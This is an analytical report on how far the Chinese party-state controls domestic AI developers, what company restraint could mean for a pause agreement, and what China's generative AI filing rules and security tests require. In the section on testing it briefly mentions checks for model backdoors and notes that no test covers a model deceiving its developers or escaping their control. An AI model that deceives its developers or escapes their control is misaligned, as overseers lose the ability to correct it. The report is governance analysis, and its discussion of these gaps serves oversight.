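# Party-state control over Chinese AI companies and what company restraint means in China

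## Chinese AI companies, the party-state above them, and the kinds of restraint

About ten companies in China build large general-purpose AI models. All of them work under the party-state, which is the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs. The party-state can license their products, fund them, summon their founders or block their deals. Company restraint is a developer's decision to delay, limit or forgo training, releasing or using a model that it could otherwise build or sell. When a Chinese developer holds a model back, it may have chosen to do so itself, an official may have asked it to, or it may lack the chips.

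The difference became pressing in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of the US developer Anthropic, called for the industry to coordinate on a slower pace and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. The US developers who proposed slowing down named China as the obstacle. A pause agreement, in which developers or states agree to slow or stop frontier AI development for a time, is of little use to them unless Chinese companies can join it and keep their word.

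### The developers

In WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese corporate filings, the analysts single out five independent developers that have pulled clear of the rest since 2023:

- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, is the laboratory that Liang Wenfeng started in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Its R1 model drew the world's attention to Chinese AI in early 2025, and its current line is V4.
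- Moonshot AI, in Beijing, also dates from 2023. Under its founder Yang Zhilin it concentrates on a single line of models, Kimi, as Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders* describes.
- Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019 and builds the GLM models.
- MiniMax, founded in Shanghai in 2021, builds language models (the latest is M4), the companion chatbot Xingye and, as reported by Liu (2026), in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*, the H3 video generator.
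- StepFun, also in Shanghai, develops open-source models. Jiang Daxin, who once worked at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, co-founded it in 2023.

Five older technology groups compete with them and have frontier models of their own, that is, general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day:

- Alibaba, the e-commerce group, builds the Qwen models, which developers use from Southeast Asia to the Middle East.
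- Tencent, owner of the messaging platform WeChat, builds the Hunyuan models, of which Hy4 is the newest.
- ByteDance, owner of TikTok, runs Doubao, which Gordon (2026), in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze*, calls China's most-used AI app, and keeps most of its models closed.
- Baidu, the search company, builds the ERNIE models and the Kunlunxin chips. It favoured closed models for years before turning to open release, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.
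- Huawei, the telecommunications group, matters to the others mainly through its Ascend chips, on which DeepSeek and Zhipu have trained some of their models.

Tencent has invested in all five independents and Alibaba in three, so both platforms finance companies they compete with. State funds also hold stakes in several of the independents. Other lists include different companies. *Red Lines* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, counts seven leading developers and leaves out StepFun, ByteDance and Huawei.

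How close these companies are to the frontier depends on the test. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a set of professional tasks in fields such as finance, law and cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12% of them, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 5.4% and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 2.7%, according to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026). On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, V4.1 Flash scored 36.8 against 56.3 for Claude Opus 5 without tools, but 63.9 against 63.6 with web search and code execution, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. The Chinese companies are clearly behind in computing power. The research group Epoch AI puts their largest training runs at roughly 2×10²⁵ arithmetic operations, as cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). That is a fifth of the 10²⁶ that several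 governments have used as a threshold for the most powerful models. A pause by Chinese companies alone would therefore have little effect on the frontier. Its value would be in removing American developers' reason to hurry.

### Regulators and promoters

*Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, by the policy analyst Matt Sheehan, maps the bodies that make Chinese AI policy. He wrote it after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI. Sheehan warns that outsiders can barely see the turf wars among these bodies and that parts of his map are informed speculation. He is firm, however, that real political power lies with the Party, which exercises it through reporting lines or through Party committees inside state organisations.

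The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator, wrote and enforces most of the binding rules on AI, covering recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of synthetic content. It also serves as the office of a Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, which puts it close to the top leadership. Companies deal with it mainly through filing, in which a generative AI service must pass a security assessment and enter the CAC's list before the public can use it. For most of the past five years the CAC focused most on political content, but it now also pays attention to cyberattacks, psychological harm and AI agents.

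TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, sits under the CAC and turns broad rules into tests that engineers can run. In 2025, TC260 and the state's cybersecurity coordinator, CNCERT, published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks that devotes considerable space to extreme ones such as loss of human control. A TC260 working group is now writing standards based on that catalogue.

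The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is responsible for getting AI into factories, networks and products. It also co-signs the CAC's regulations and supplies technical work for them, much of it through the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a ministry think tank that sets standards and tests and certifies products. CAICT gathers companies' safety commitments through an industry body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). These commitments therefore go to MIIT, whose main job is industrial growth, rather than to the CAC.

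The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning commission, influences funding and has a broad view of the economy. Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT appeared, the leadership asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across ministries, although Beijing never announced the role and outsiders cannot tell how well the coordination works. The NDRC also leads the "AI+" plan, which aims to spread AI throughout the economy.

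These mandates conflict in practice. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft regulation on generative AI that required developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and output, a standard that analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, call effectively impossible. Chinese scholars held roundtables against it, and Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version in July was milder, and the NDRC appeared on it as the second signatory, ahead of five other agencies. The narrower scope of the state's information controls matters a good deal for restraint. The draft would have applied them to all training data, while the final text, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), applies them only to output that the general public can reach.

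Carnegie's analysts see a cycle here. When the leadership feels technologically secure it tightens control, and when it feels behind it loosens. In the confident years from 2020 to 2022 Beijing halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the payments company that grew out of Alibaba, and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. ChatGPT then shook that confidence and the rules softened. Since DeepSeek's R1 the signals have diverged, with Chinese AI strong and the wider economy weak, and the analysts do not claim to know which will win. The record of 2026 fits that uncertainty:

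- On 8 May the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued guidelines on AI agents whose title, as given in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, pairs "Standardised Application" with "Innovative Development".
- In June MIIT set out 17 tasks for joining AI to the communications industry, with goals running to 2030, as reported in Global Times' *China’s top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* (2026).
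- In July, as described by Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, the authorities began building a benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations.

State bodies may react differently when a company wants to hold a model back. The CAC has little reason to object if a risky chatbot never reaches the public. An agency responsible for spreading AI through industry might object strongly, as might a city government that has invested in the company. How much an objection matters depends on which office raises it and how far up the Party hierarchy it has support.

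### Four kinds of restraint

A company can hold back by not training a model, not releasing it, releasing it with safeguards, or not publishing its weights. Only the first two slow frontier AI development, and not releasing a model does so less reliably than not training it.

A developer that decides not to train, or stops a training run partway, gives up the capability itself. Outsiders also find this decision the hardest to distinguish from inability. Zhipu planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. Sources cited in The Standard's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development, sources say* attribute the delay partly to better American defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A US rule that took effect on 19 November, restricting Chinese access to advanced chips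 in overseas data centres, could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access. If these constraints kept either company from releasing a major model for a year, the delay would look much like a voluntary slowdown from abroad.

Not releasing a model means finishing it and keeping it in-house, which denies it to the public and competitors and forgoes the revenue. The company's own staff can still use the model, however, and may use it to help develop the next one. That is a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with less and less human involvement. A developer that withholds a model from customers while its researchers use it heavily slows the spread of AI products more than it slows progress at the frontier. Withholding a model is full restraint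 only if the company also restricts internal use.

One kind of restraint is to release a model with safeguards, without delaying it. Tencent announced Hy4 in November 2026 and reported that it had removed material teaching cyberattacks from the training data. It also reported that its own security laboratories had found no prominent risk in the model's offensive abilities. Hy4 scored 30.4 out of 100 on a test of designing biological experiments, well below the leading models, and Tencent concluded that it had not seen the model make biological harm much easier. Filtering the data was a modest form of restraint, but the biology result mostly reflects a weaker model. All of these findings come from Tencent itself.

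One kind of restraint is keeping a model's weights, its trained parameters, private. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards. Chinese companies have reached foreign users mainly through open-weight models, whose weights are public, and US companies have used these models too. The coding start-up Cursor built its Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Meta trained Muse Spark partly with Qwen. Keeping weights private denies outsiders this help and makes it harder to misuse the model unobserved, but it doesn't slow the developer's own work.

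Money usually explains whether a company publishes its models' weights. In August 2026 Alibaba announced that it would publish the weights of a model in its top Max series for the first time. Three months later it launched the next one, Qwen4-Max Preview, only by monthly subscription and said nothing about open weights. Gordon had noted in April that pressure to earn money might be pushing Alibaba and Zhipu towards closed releases. But the state has also begun to take an interest. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed requiring a licence to export the core technology, including weights, of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, holding at least two trillion parameters, or ranking among the world's top ten on any of several measures. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the ministry cited the danger of misuse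 and the need to keep AI under human control, and promised simpler procedures for open-source technology. The draft did not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 4 November. But if the rule becomes final, a company that stops publishing weights could be protecting its revenue, worrying about misuse or waiting for a licence, and its announcement may look the same in each case.

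### Three questions to ask of any case

1. Would the company have held back without the state?
2. Could it go on holding back if the state objected?
3. Could it promise this to outsiders and be believed?

Judging a company's motive means asking whether it would have acted the same way without state pressure. Direct evidence will usually be missing, because officials seldom publish informal requests and may not have made one. Carnegie's analysts suggest that Chinese developers, who had fairly wide latitude over frontier safety, may now hesitate to depart from norms that the Party apparatus merely implies. A company that guesses what officials want and does it has received no order, yet it would have behaved differently under another government. Comparing developers helps identify the motive. If they all stop releasing their model weights within the same month, a ministry is the likely cause,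 but if only one stops while its rivals continue, its finances are a better place to look for the reason.

Whether a company's restraint could survive an objection from Beijing depends on power, and the Ant case shows how much Beijing has. Soon after Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, publicly criticised China's regulators, Beijing halted Ant's listing. It was punishing a very large company for defiance, so the case does not show that it would punish a developer for moving slowly. According to a later essay in War on the Rocks, AI founders have since had more freedom. The kind of restraint probably matters too. Withholding a chatbot does the state little harm, whereas stopping the training of frontier models would conflict with a national plan. In 2023 the legal scholar Zhang Linghan used a turn of phrase common in Party circles to title an analysis of the generative AI rules, "Failing to develop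 is the greatest threat to security."

Whether outsiders believe a company's promise of restraint depends partly on whether they can check it. Anyone can see within minutes whether a company has posted its weights, and a release is nearly as visible. Almost nobody can see a training run in a private company's data centre or on rented machines abroad. The promises that are easiest to verify therefore concern the kinds of restraint that do least to slow frontier AI development. Stock-market listings help a little because they require Zhipu and MiniMax to publish accounts, but those accounts do not list training runs.

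Outsiders might trust restraint that a company did not choose. Suppose the commerce ministry refuses a licence and a developer keeps its weights private as a result. The company would deserve no credit for caution, but outsiders might still trust its restraint more than a voluntary pledge, because the ministry could hold the company's rivals to the same rule. They would be trusting the ministry, though, and it could reverse its decision.

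## Three views on whether a Chinese company's restraint is its own

People who ask whether a Chinese developer could keep a promise to slow down tend to hold one of three views. The instrument view is that the companies are instruments of the party-state, so a company's promise is either Beijing's promise or worth nothing. The rivalry view is that they are commercial rivals that make most of their own decisions within political limits, which leaves room for restraint of their own. The single-decision view is that state control is an advantage, because one decision in Beijing could bind every company at once. Most of the writers behind these views were discussing something else, such as national security or industrial policy, so applying their arguments to a pause agreement is often an inference.

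### Companies as instruments of the party-state

Daniel Remler, who worked on AI policy at the US State Department, makes the case at length in the CNAS report *Red Lines*. He relies on four premises:

1. Chinese law obliges every organisation and citizen to assist the state's intelligence work, and a separate cybersecurity law requires cooperation with the security services.
2. The Party tolerates no independent centres of power and, in Remler's phrase, "collapses the boundaries" between state, military and private sector.
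3. When the Party asks something of a company, the company has neither the legal basis nor the political space to refuse.
4. The Party treats AI as a means of political control, economic dominance and competition with other great powers.

Remler concludes that any company in China can function as an instrument of state power. He writes about the dangers that Chinese models pose to the United States, and his recommendations cover testing, security alerts and cooperation with allies. His conclusion can be extended to company restraint. If he is right and DeepSeek promised to train no larger models for a year, it could keep the promise only as long as Beijing approved, so foreigners might as well have dealt with Beijing instead.

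That step is a little too quick, because Remler's third premise concerns what happens when the Party asks, and a promise that the Party never overrides may still hold. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company would keep its promise 90% of the time if left alone, and that Beijing would leave it alone 80% of the time. Outsiders should then expect it to keep the promise 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8). Anyone who calls company promises worthless has to think that Beijing would step in most of the time, which is a claim about what Beijing wants as well as about its power.

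Amodei's plan for slowing down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), includes a milder version of the instrument view. He wants independent evaluators inside each frontier company, then common standards and limits on pace among companies "within democratic countries", and finally an attempt by democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In the last two steps, American companies make promises to one another, while China takes part through its government. He warns that if the US slows by more than its lead, "CCP-associated projects" will pull ahead. "Associated" could cover anything from a military laboratory to a private start-up that has filed a chatbot with the CAC.

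Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, quotes Amodei's warning to dispute the fear behind it. On a trip to Washington, she asked people how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the anxiety about China is more psychological than technical. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, likewise finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", though he agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues. Both criticisms concern the race and not whether Beijing controls the companies, so someone could accept both and still distrust a promise from DeepSeek.

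The US government applied similar reasoning to DeepSeek in 2026. Remler had complained in June that Washington had sanctioned no Chinese AI developer since 2024. On 24 July the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, signed an order under a 2018 supply chain law to remove DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies, but the department did not publish it until 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. The order bars agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove tools that other companies have built on its models. It does not cover defence and intelligence systems, private businesses or individual users. Agencies could ask for exceptions within 60 days of the order, and the secretary must review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

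The department's reasons were mostly about data. DeepSeek collects personal information when users open accounts and stores it in China. Anything federal employees typed into its apps could reach Chinese officials, who might combine it with public information to learn about US programmes. The department also cited security flaws in the company's iPhone app and the possibility of malware in the models. It had less evidence about the company's independence. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the order describes DeepSeek as privately owned, and the case for state control rests on Chinese law. Yeni Şafak's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian networks over security risks* quotes a description of that law as giving the state's cyber and intelligence agencies "extensive authority" to access private company infrastructure.

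This argument is about what Beijing could do, which may be enough to justify keeping a product off government computers. The department did not establish that DeepSeek had passed on any government data, as Outlook India's *US Orders Removal Of DeepSeek From Federal Agency Systems* points out. In June 2025 a US official went further, telling Reuters that DeepSeek was assisting Chinese military and intelligence operations. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* repeats the claim without further evidence. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. That falls well short of saying the government directed the copying, and a company has commercial reasons to copy a stronger rival cheaply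 whatever officials know about it.

The order names only DeepSeek, although Chinese law, if that is the reason for the ban, applies equally to Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* adds that some of the privacy concerns would fit American models too. The data argument is also weaker for open weights, since an agency could run DeepSeek's model on its own machines without sending its prompts to China. In Global Times' *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua says that Washington can block the models inside federal agencies, but anyone else can download and run them.

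Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*, reported that DeepSeek had not responded to a request for comment. The response in the headline came from China's foreign ministry, whose spokeswoman, Mao Ning, accused Washington of "overstretching" the concept of national security. The commerce ministry called the restrictions discriminatory and demanded their withdrawal. China Daily's *China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the ministry said Chinese AI companies obey the laws of the countries where they operate and that the two governments should use their AI dialogue to manage such differences. CNA's *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* reports that the ministry also accused the US of disregarding what Xi and Trump had agreed.

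In their reported remarks, neither ministry addressed the point about intelligence powers, though the commerce ministry mentioned China's data privacy laws. The exchange is poor evidence about who runs DeepSeek. Governments defend exporters they do not control, and a private company caught in a dispute between two great powers has good reason to let its government respond, so DeepSeek's silence is consistent with both independence and state control.

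Anyone who holds the instrument view can pursue a pause in two ways, by making a deal with Beijing or by slowing down only as far as the American lead allows and asking China for nothing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests the second option would shrink that lead less than many people assume. It estimates that Chinese developers trail by about six to seven months, and would trail by 13 to 14 if they could not learn from American models and methods. If US companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese companies would have roughly six months less of fresh material to learn from, so they would slow down without having promised anything. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from hardware, since the US has about nine times China's AI computing power.

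A company that refused the Party and suffered nothing for it would count against the instrument view, as would a pledge that a company kept to the state's disadvantage. Remler concedes that "practical friction" slows the military's use of civilian technology, but that is not the same as companies refusing to cooperate. The companies that lobbied against the draft generative AI rules in 2023 did change the outcome, but the rules were not yet final and the leadership wanted faster growth. The instrument view is hard to test because its central claim is about a power that Beijing may seldom use, and a company that the Party has never asked for anything will behave much like a free one.

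### Commercial rivals inside political limits

Holders of the rivalry view start from what the companies do from day to day. Their argument has these premises:

1. Private companies build most of China's models, while state bodies concentrate on specialised tools and infrastructure.
2. The companies compete hard with one another and mostly choose products that will sell.
3. Beijing sets political limits and broad aims, and local governments compete to attract developers with money.
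4. Inside those limits, developers have largely set their own policies on frontier safety.

Therefore, when officials have left a matter open, a developer's decision to hold back or press ahead is probably its own.

The evidence for the first three premises comes mainly from filings. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 records of generative AI models that developers had registered with regulators up to November 2025. Private companies had dominated both building and deploying models since 2023. Among state-owned groups, Inspur had seven models, China Telecom five and China Mobile three. Universities and public bodies mostly built models for a single field, such as Tongji University's civil engineering model. DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose founders talk publicly about artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most kinds of work), were in the minority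 even among leading developers. Most of the others had spread their filings over products with an obvious buyer, such as shopping assistants, office tools and virtual presenters for livestreams.

In Qian's data, the state appears mostly as local governments that pay companies to file models. Five provinces, whose cities and districts offer these rewards, account for more than 80% of model development and deployment. Xuhui District in Shanghai raised its reward per model from 2 million yuan in 2023 to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) in 2025. That is more than the roughly $535,000 MiniMax reported spending on rented computing to train its M1 model. Such rewards encourage companies to file more models rather than hold back. Qian calls the result a hybrid of planning and market, in which officials care about local totals and companies can shop around for the best terms.

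Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment call the "AI+" plan closer to a "policy meme" than to a programme with clear duties for each ministry. It signals what the leadership wants, and provinces and companies then use its name to raise money for their own projects. Attention from top leaders can also give company heads a chance to influence the officials who regulate them. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, writing about China's AI conference in the summer of 2025, compared the scene to classic capitalism, with more than 5,000 AI companies, not all of which would survive the next five or ten years.

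The registry doesn't show who made a decision or why, and it covers only services for the public in China. It records families of models rather than versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, and it leaves out internal systems, military work and services abroad, as Qian acknowledges. These are the places where someone like Remler would look for the Party's influence. He could accept nearly all of her findings, because private companies in fierce competition can still obey an order when it arrives. The two views conflict mainly over how often such orders come and whether companies act in anticipation of them.

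The rivalry view was also better supported in 2025 than it is now. Carnegie's analysts themselves thought that developers' latitude on frontier safety might be shrinking. They cited reports that provincial officials were screening DeepSeek's investors and that some of its staff had handed in their passports. Both their paper and Qian's study came before June 2026, when a state fund bought a voting stake in DeepSeek.

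If, as the rivalry view holds, restraint can be a company's own, foreign developers could discuss a pause agreement with Chinese companies as well as the government, and offering a company inducements such as access to customers or capital might work. But around ten developers would have to agree. Each would worry that the others would carry on, and those furthest behind would gain most from doing so while the leaders waited. Even if DeepSeek alone made a sincere promise to pause, ByteDance could take its users. Without the state, nobody in China could enforce the agreement.

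The rivalry view would be less plausible if rival companies all changed course at once, or if a company announced a delay and then dropped it after meeting with officials. Evidence that ministries approve individual training runs or set targets for them would weaken the view even more, because it would mean the state takes part in the decision that matters most for frontier AI.

### One decision in Beijing

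The single-decision view takes over Remler's premise about power and draws a hopeful conclusion from it. If no company can refuse when the Party asks for help, no company can refuse when the Party tells it to stop. Spelled out, the argument is short:

1. Beijing can compel every developer in the country.
2. Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI and say that they want to coordinate with other countries.
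3. If they decided to slow down, therefore, a single order would do what American companies cannot easily do by agreement among themselves.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the contrast with the United States. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination among companies in democratic countries are "legally challenging" and would need government support. In China, the government could simply order companies to coordinate.

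MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) can be used to support the second premise. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Its memo, last updated on 13 October, collects statements from Xi Jinping, other senior officials, state bodies and scientists as signs that China is willing to coordinate. MIRI does not argue there that one order would bind every company, and the statements are uneven evidence of what Beijing would order. Scientists such as Yi Zeng, who has signed a call to pause giant AI experiments, can advise the leadership but can't make commitments for it. The officials who can make them speak mostly of governance, shared frameworks and keeping AI under human control, all of which someone could want while still wanting to build the most powerful models as fast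 as possible.

The commentator Richard Hanania supports the first premise in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?* by pointing to how readily the Chinese state uses force against anything it considers harmful. His example is the Chinese version of a trailer for the video game Grand Theft Auto 6, which blurs out smoking, dancing and cleavage. Hanania thinks the change was probably pre-emptive, in which case the state got what it wanted without issuing an order.

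Beijing has a strong record of acting against companies and whole industries. Besides halting Ant's listing, it opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi right after its American listing, and it wrecked the for-profit tutoring business, which Carnegie's analysts count among industries worth tens of billions of dollars. But a training run is harder for officials to find than a tutoring school, and the filing system would be of little help. To enforce an order to stop training, Beijing would need a new kind of reporting, probably on chips and electricity. It would also depend on local officials, some of whom have spent three years paying companies for new models.

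Hanania himself raises the most awkward question for this view. If the Chinese state suppresses potential harms so readily, why isn't it already slowing AI research? Chinese companies trail American ones, so the leadership may expect any loss of control to happen in the US first. It may also regard the danger as remote, or care more about growth while the wider economy is weak, as Carnegie's account of recent policy would suggest. These explanations are all compatible with Beijing having the power to slow AI research, but they cast doubt on whether it wants to. The single-decision view would look stronger if Beijing first ordered something small but burdensome, such as a ceiling on the size of training runs, and the companies complied.

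In a pause agreement, this view favours a deal between governments, with one signature on the Chinese side. If ten companies each made their own promise, some might break theirs while others kept them, but a reversal in Beijing would release all ten at once. An authority that could stop every Chinese developer could also merge them, so central power need not lead to restraint. Among the objections to his own argument, Parrack lists the possibility that China pools its computing power while the US cannot. If, at his ratio of nine to one, five American companies shared nine units evenly and ten Chinese companies shared one, each American company would have 1.8 units and each Chinese company 0.1. A single Chinese project with the whole unit would have ten times as much as each separate Chinese company and more than half as much as each American one.

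### Where the views part

The three views give different answers on four points.

| Point in dispute | Instrument view | Rivalry view | Single-decision view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does state control reach decisions about training? | It can whenever the Party asks | Seldom; officials police what the public sees and reward output | It could, and this is what makes a deal possible |
| Do company pledges have content of their own? | None beyond Beijing's consent | Some, where officials have left a question open | Little, but a deal can do without it |
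| What does Beijing want from AI? | Power at home and abroad | Growth and control, in shifting proportions | Protection against losing control, at least in part |
| Could anyone check a deal? | Only with evidence that Beijing can't shape | Company by company, from conduct and commercial records | Yes, if Beijing opens its own monitoring to outsiders |

The dispute over training is partly about what counts as control. Remler notes that the rules on generative AI give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. That access lets officials inspect a model, but it doesn't necessarily mean they decide whether a company builds the next one or how large to make it. Chinese officials may also influence training without mentioning training, by deciding who gets chips, money and cheap computing.

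Whether pledges have content of their own is the easiest of the four to investigate, because companies publish them. A pledge that repeats what regulators already demand provides no information about the company. A pledge would be more informative if it went beyond the rules, differed from what rivals have signed and cost money to keep. Even such a pledge would not rule out the instrument view unless officials objected to it and the company kept it anyway.

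Both sides can quote Xi on what Beijing wants. Remler's premise about power and MIRI's collection of warnings may both be accurate, since a government can want to dominate a technology and also fear losing control of it. The disagreement is about which motive would prevail if the two conflicted, and speeches are weak evidence on that. What the state funds, and whether it ever gives up a capability it could have had, would be better evidence. Carnegie's cycle of tightening and loosening suggests that the answer could change within a few years, so an agreement signed when Beijing is cautious might have to hold after it becomes confident.

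The views also affect who could do the checking. Amodei proposes evaluators with access close to an employee's. In China they would need the state's permission to work, and a Chinese institute that employed them would face the same laws as the developer. Anyone who distrusts DeepSeek's word because of state control has to distrust a Chinese auditor's too. On the rivalry view, an auditor with a reputation to protect might be worth having. On the instrument view, foreign evaluators with guaranteed access, or evidence that outsiders can gather themselves, such as data on chip shipments and large data centres' power use, would count for more than any Chinese auditor's approval.

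## What Chinese rules demand of a generative AI model, and what they leave free

The published rules show which steps in developing and using a model need an official's approval, which settles part of the dispute over whether the Chinese state takes part in training decisions. For example, a developer in Shanghai might train a large language model, use it in-house for a while and then want to offer it to the Chinese public as a chatbot.

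### From training to launch

The main regulation for this developer is the Interim Measures on generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023 and is milder than the draft the CAC released earlier that year. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, provides an English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 2 limits the regulation to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop and use generative AI without offering it to that public.

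Developers need no approval under the Measures to train a model or use it in-house, though other laws still apply, such as those on personal data. The exemption has no upper limit, so it would cover even a model trained with a hundred times the computing power of any Chinese model so far, provided the public could not use it.

A developer that plans to offer its model to the public has to consider censorship and other legal requirements while it is still collecting training data. Article 7 requires lawful sources for training data and for any base model, respect for intellectual property, and consent for personal information. Article 4 requires the service to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity. It also covers discrimination, trade secrets, privacy and accuracy.

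Article 17 requires the security assessment and filing only for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which plainly include a general chatbot. The developer applies through its local cyberspace office, and the CAC in Beijing completes the filing. According to *企业AI备案了吗？*, a lawyers' guide to filing on the legal site Mondaq, the application normally covers the model's origin, its training data, what the service can do, and how the company controls content and risk. Beijing city officials claimed in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance had cut the average filing time for companies there to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

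Suppose another company builds a homework helper on the Shanghai model, calling it through an interface. That company registers the app with its local cyberspace office instead of filing. Registration is a lighter procedure, available only if the underlying model has already completed filing, and the company must display the model's name and filing number. The model's filing does not cover apps built on it, though many companies assume it does, and the Mondaq guide describes local inspectors correcting one that made this mistake. An app normally still needs only registration if the company writes prompts or connects the model to a set of documents. Retraining the model so much that the company in effect controls a new one can require a full filing, but no public rule sets how much retraining that takes.

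A company needs neither procedure for a chatbot its staff use at work. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide for foreign companies, likewise says that tools for employees and internal research generally fall outside the system.

### What the tests measure

Developers rely on a technical standard for the security assessment. The current one, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation. TC260 proposed it, and some of the companies it covers helped draft it, including DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud.

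An appendix lists 31 risks, and the tests check whether a model's answers contain any of them. The main numbers are these:

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
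| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The standard also covers training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or a purchased dataset, the developer must sample it, and must not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The developer samples the data again after collection and then filters everything that remains. During training, developers must treat the safety of the model's output as one of the main measures of quality. They must also check regularly for backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

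The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight come under the heading of socialist core values: subversion of state power, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, harmful falsehoods, and anything else the law prohibits. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of individuals, including privacy and reputation. The last two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

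A developer must write at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, socialist values and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14, which makes 1,130 compulsory questions. Socialist values account for 400 of them (35%) and discrimination for 450 (40%). The bank of questions the model should refuse needs to cover only these two groups. Several items in the socialist-values group, such as terrorism and obscenity, would be on a list of banned content in many countries, so not all of the test is political censorship. But the political items come first and have the highest minimum per risk.

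The bank of questions that the model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", with at least 20 questions on each. A model that declines every question about Chinese politics will fail, so the developer has to train it to give acceptable answers.

None of the 31 risks is about a model helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, deceiving its developers, or escaping their control. An assessor could perhaps fit some of these under "national security", but the standard sets no separate test for them. The pass marks would also be too lenient for such dangers. A model that gives a forbidden answer to 100 of 1,000 sampled questions still passes, which may be tolerable for rude jokes but not for instructions on making a pathogen. A model that behaves dangerously once in every thousand prompts would, on average, do so once in the sample, which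 would hardly change its score.

It's also unclear how strictly anyone applies the standard's harder requirements. The standard, GB/T 45654, is recommended rather than mandatory, as the "T" indicates, though developers have good reason to follow it because it supports filing. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the stricter requirements are enforceable, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace models quickly.

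### A list that keeps growing

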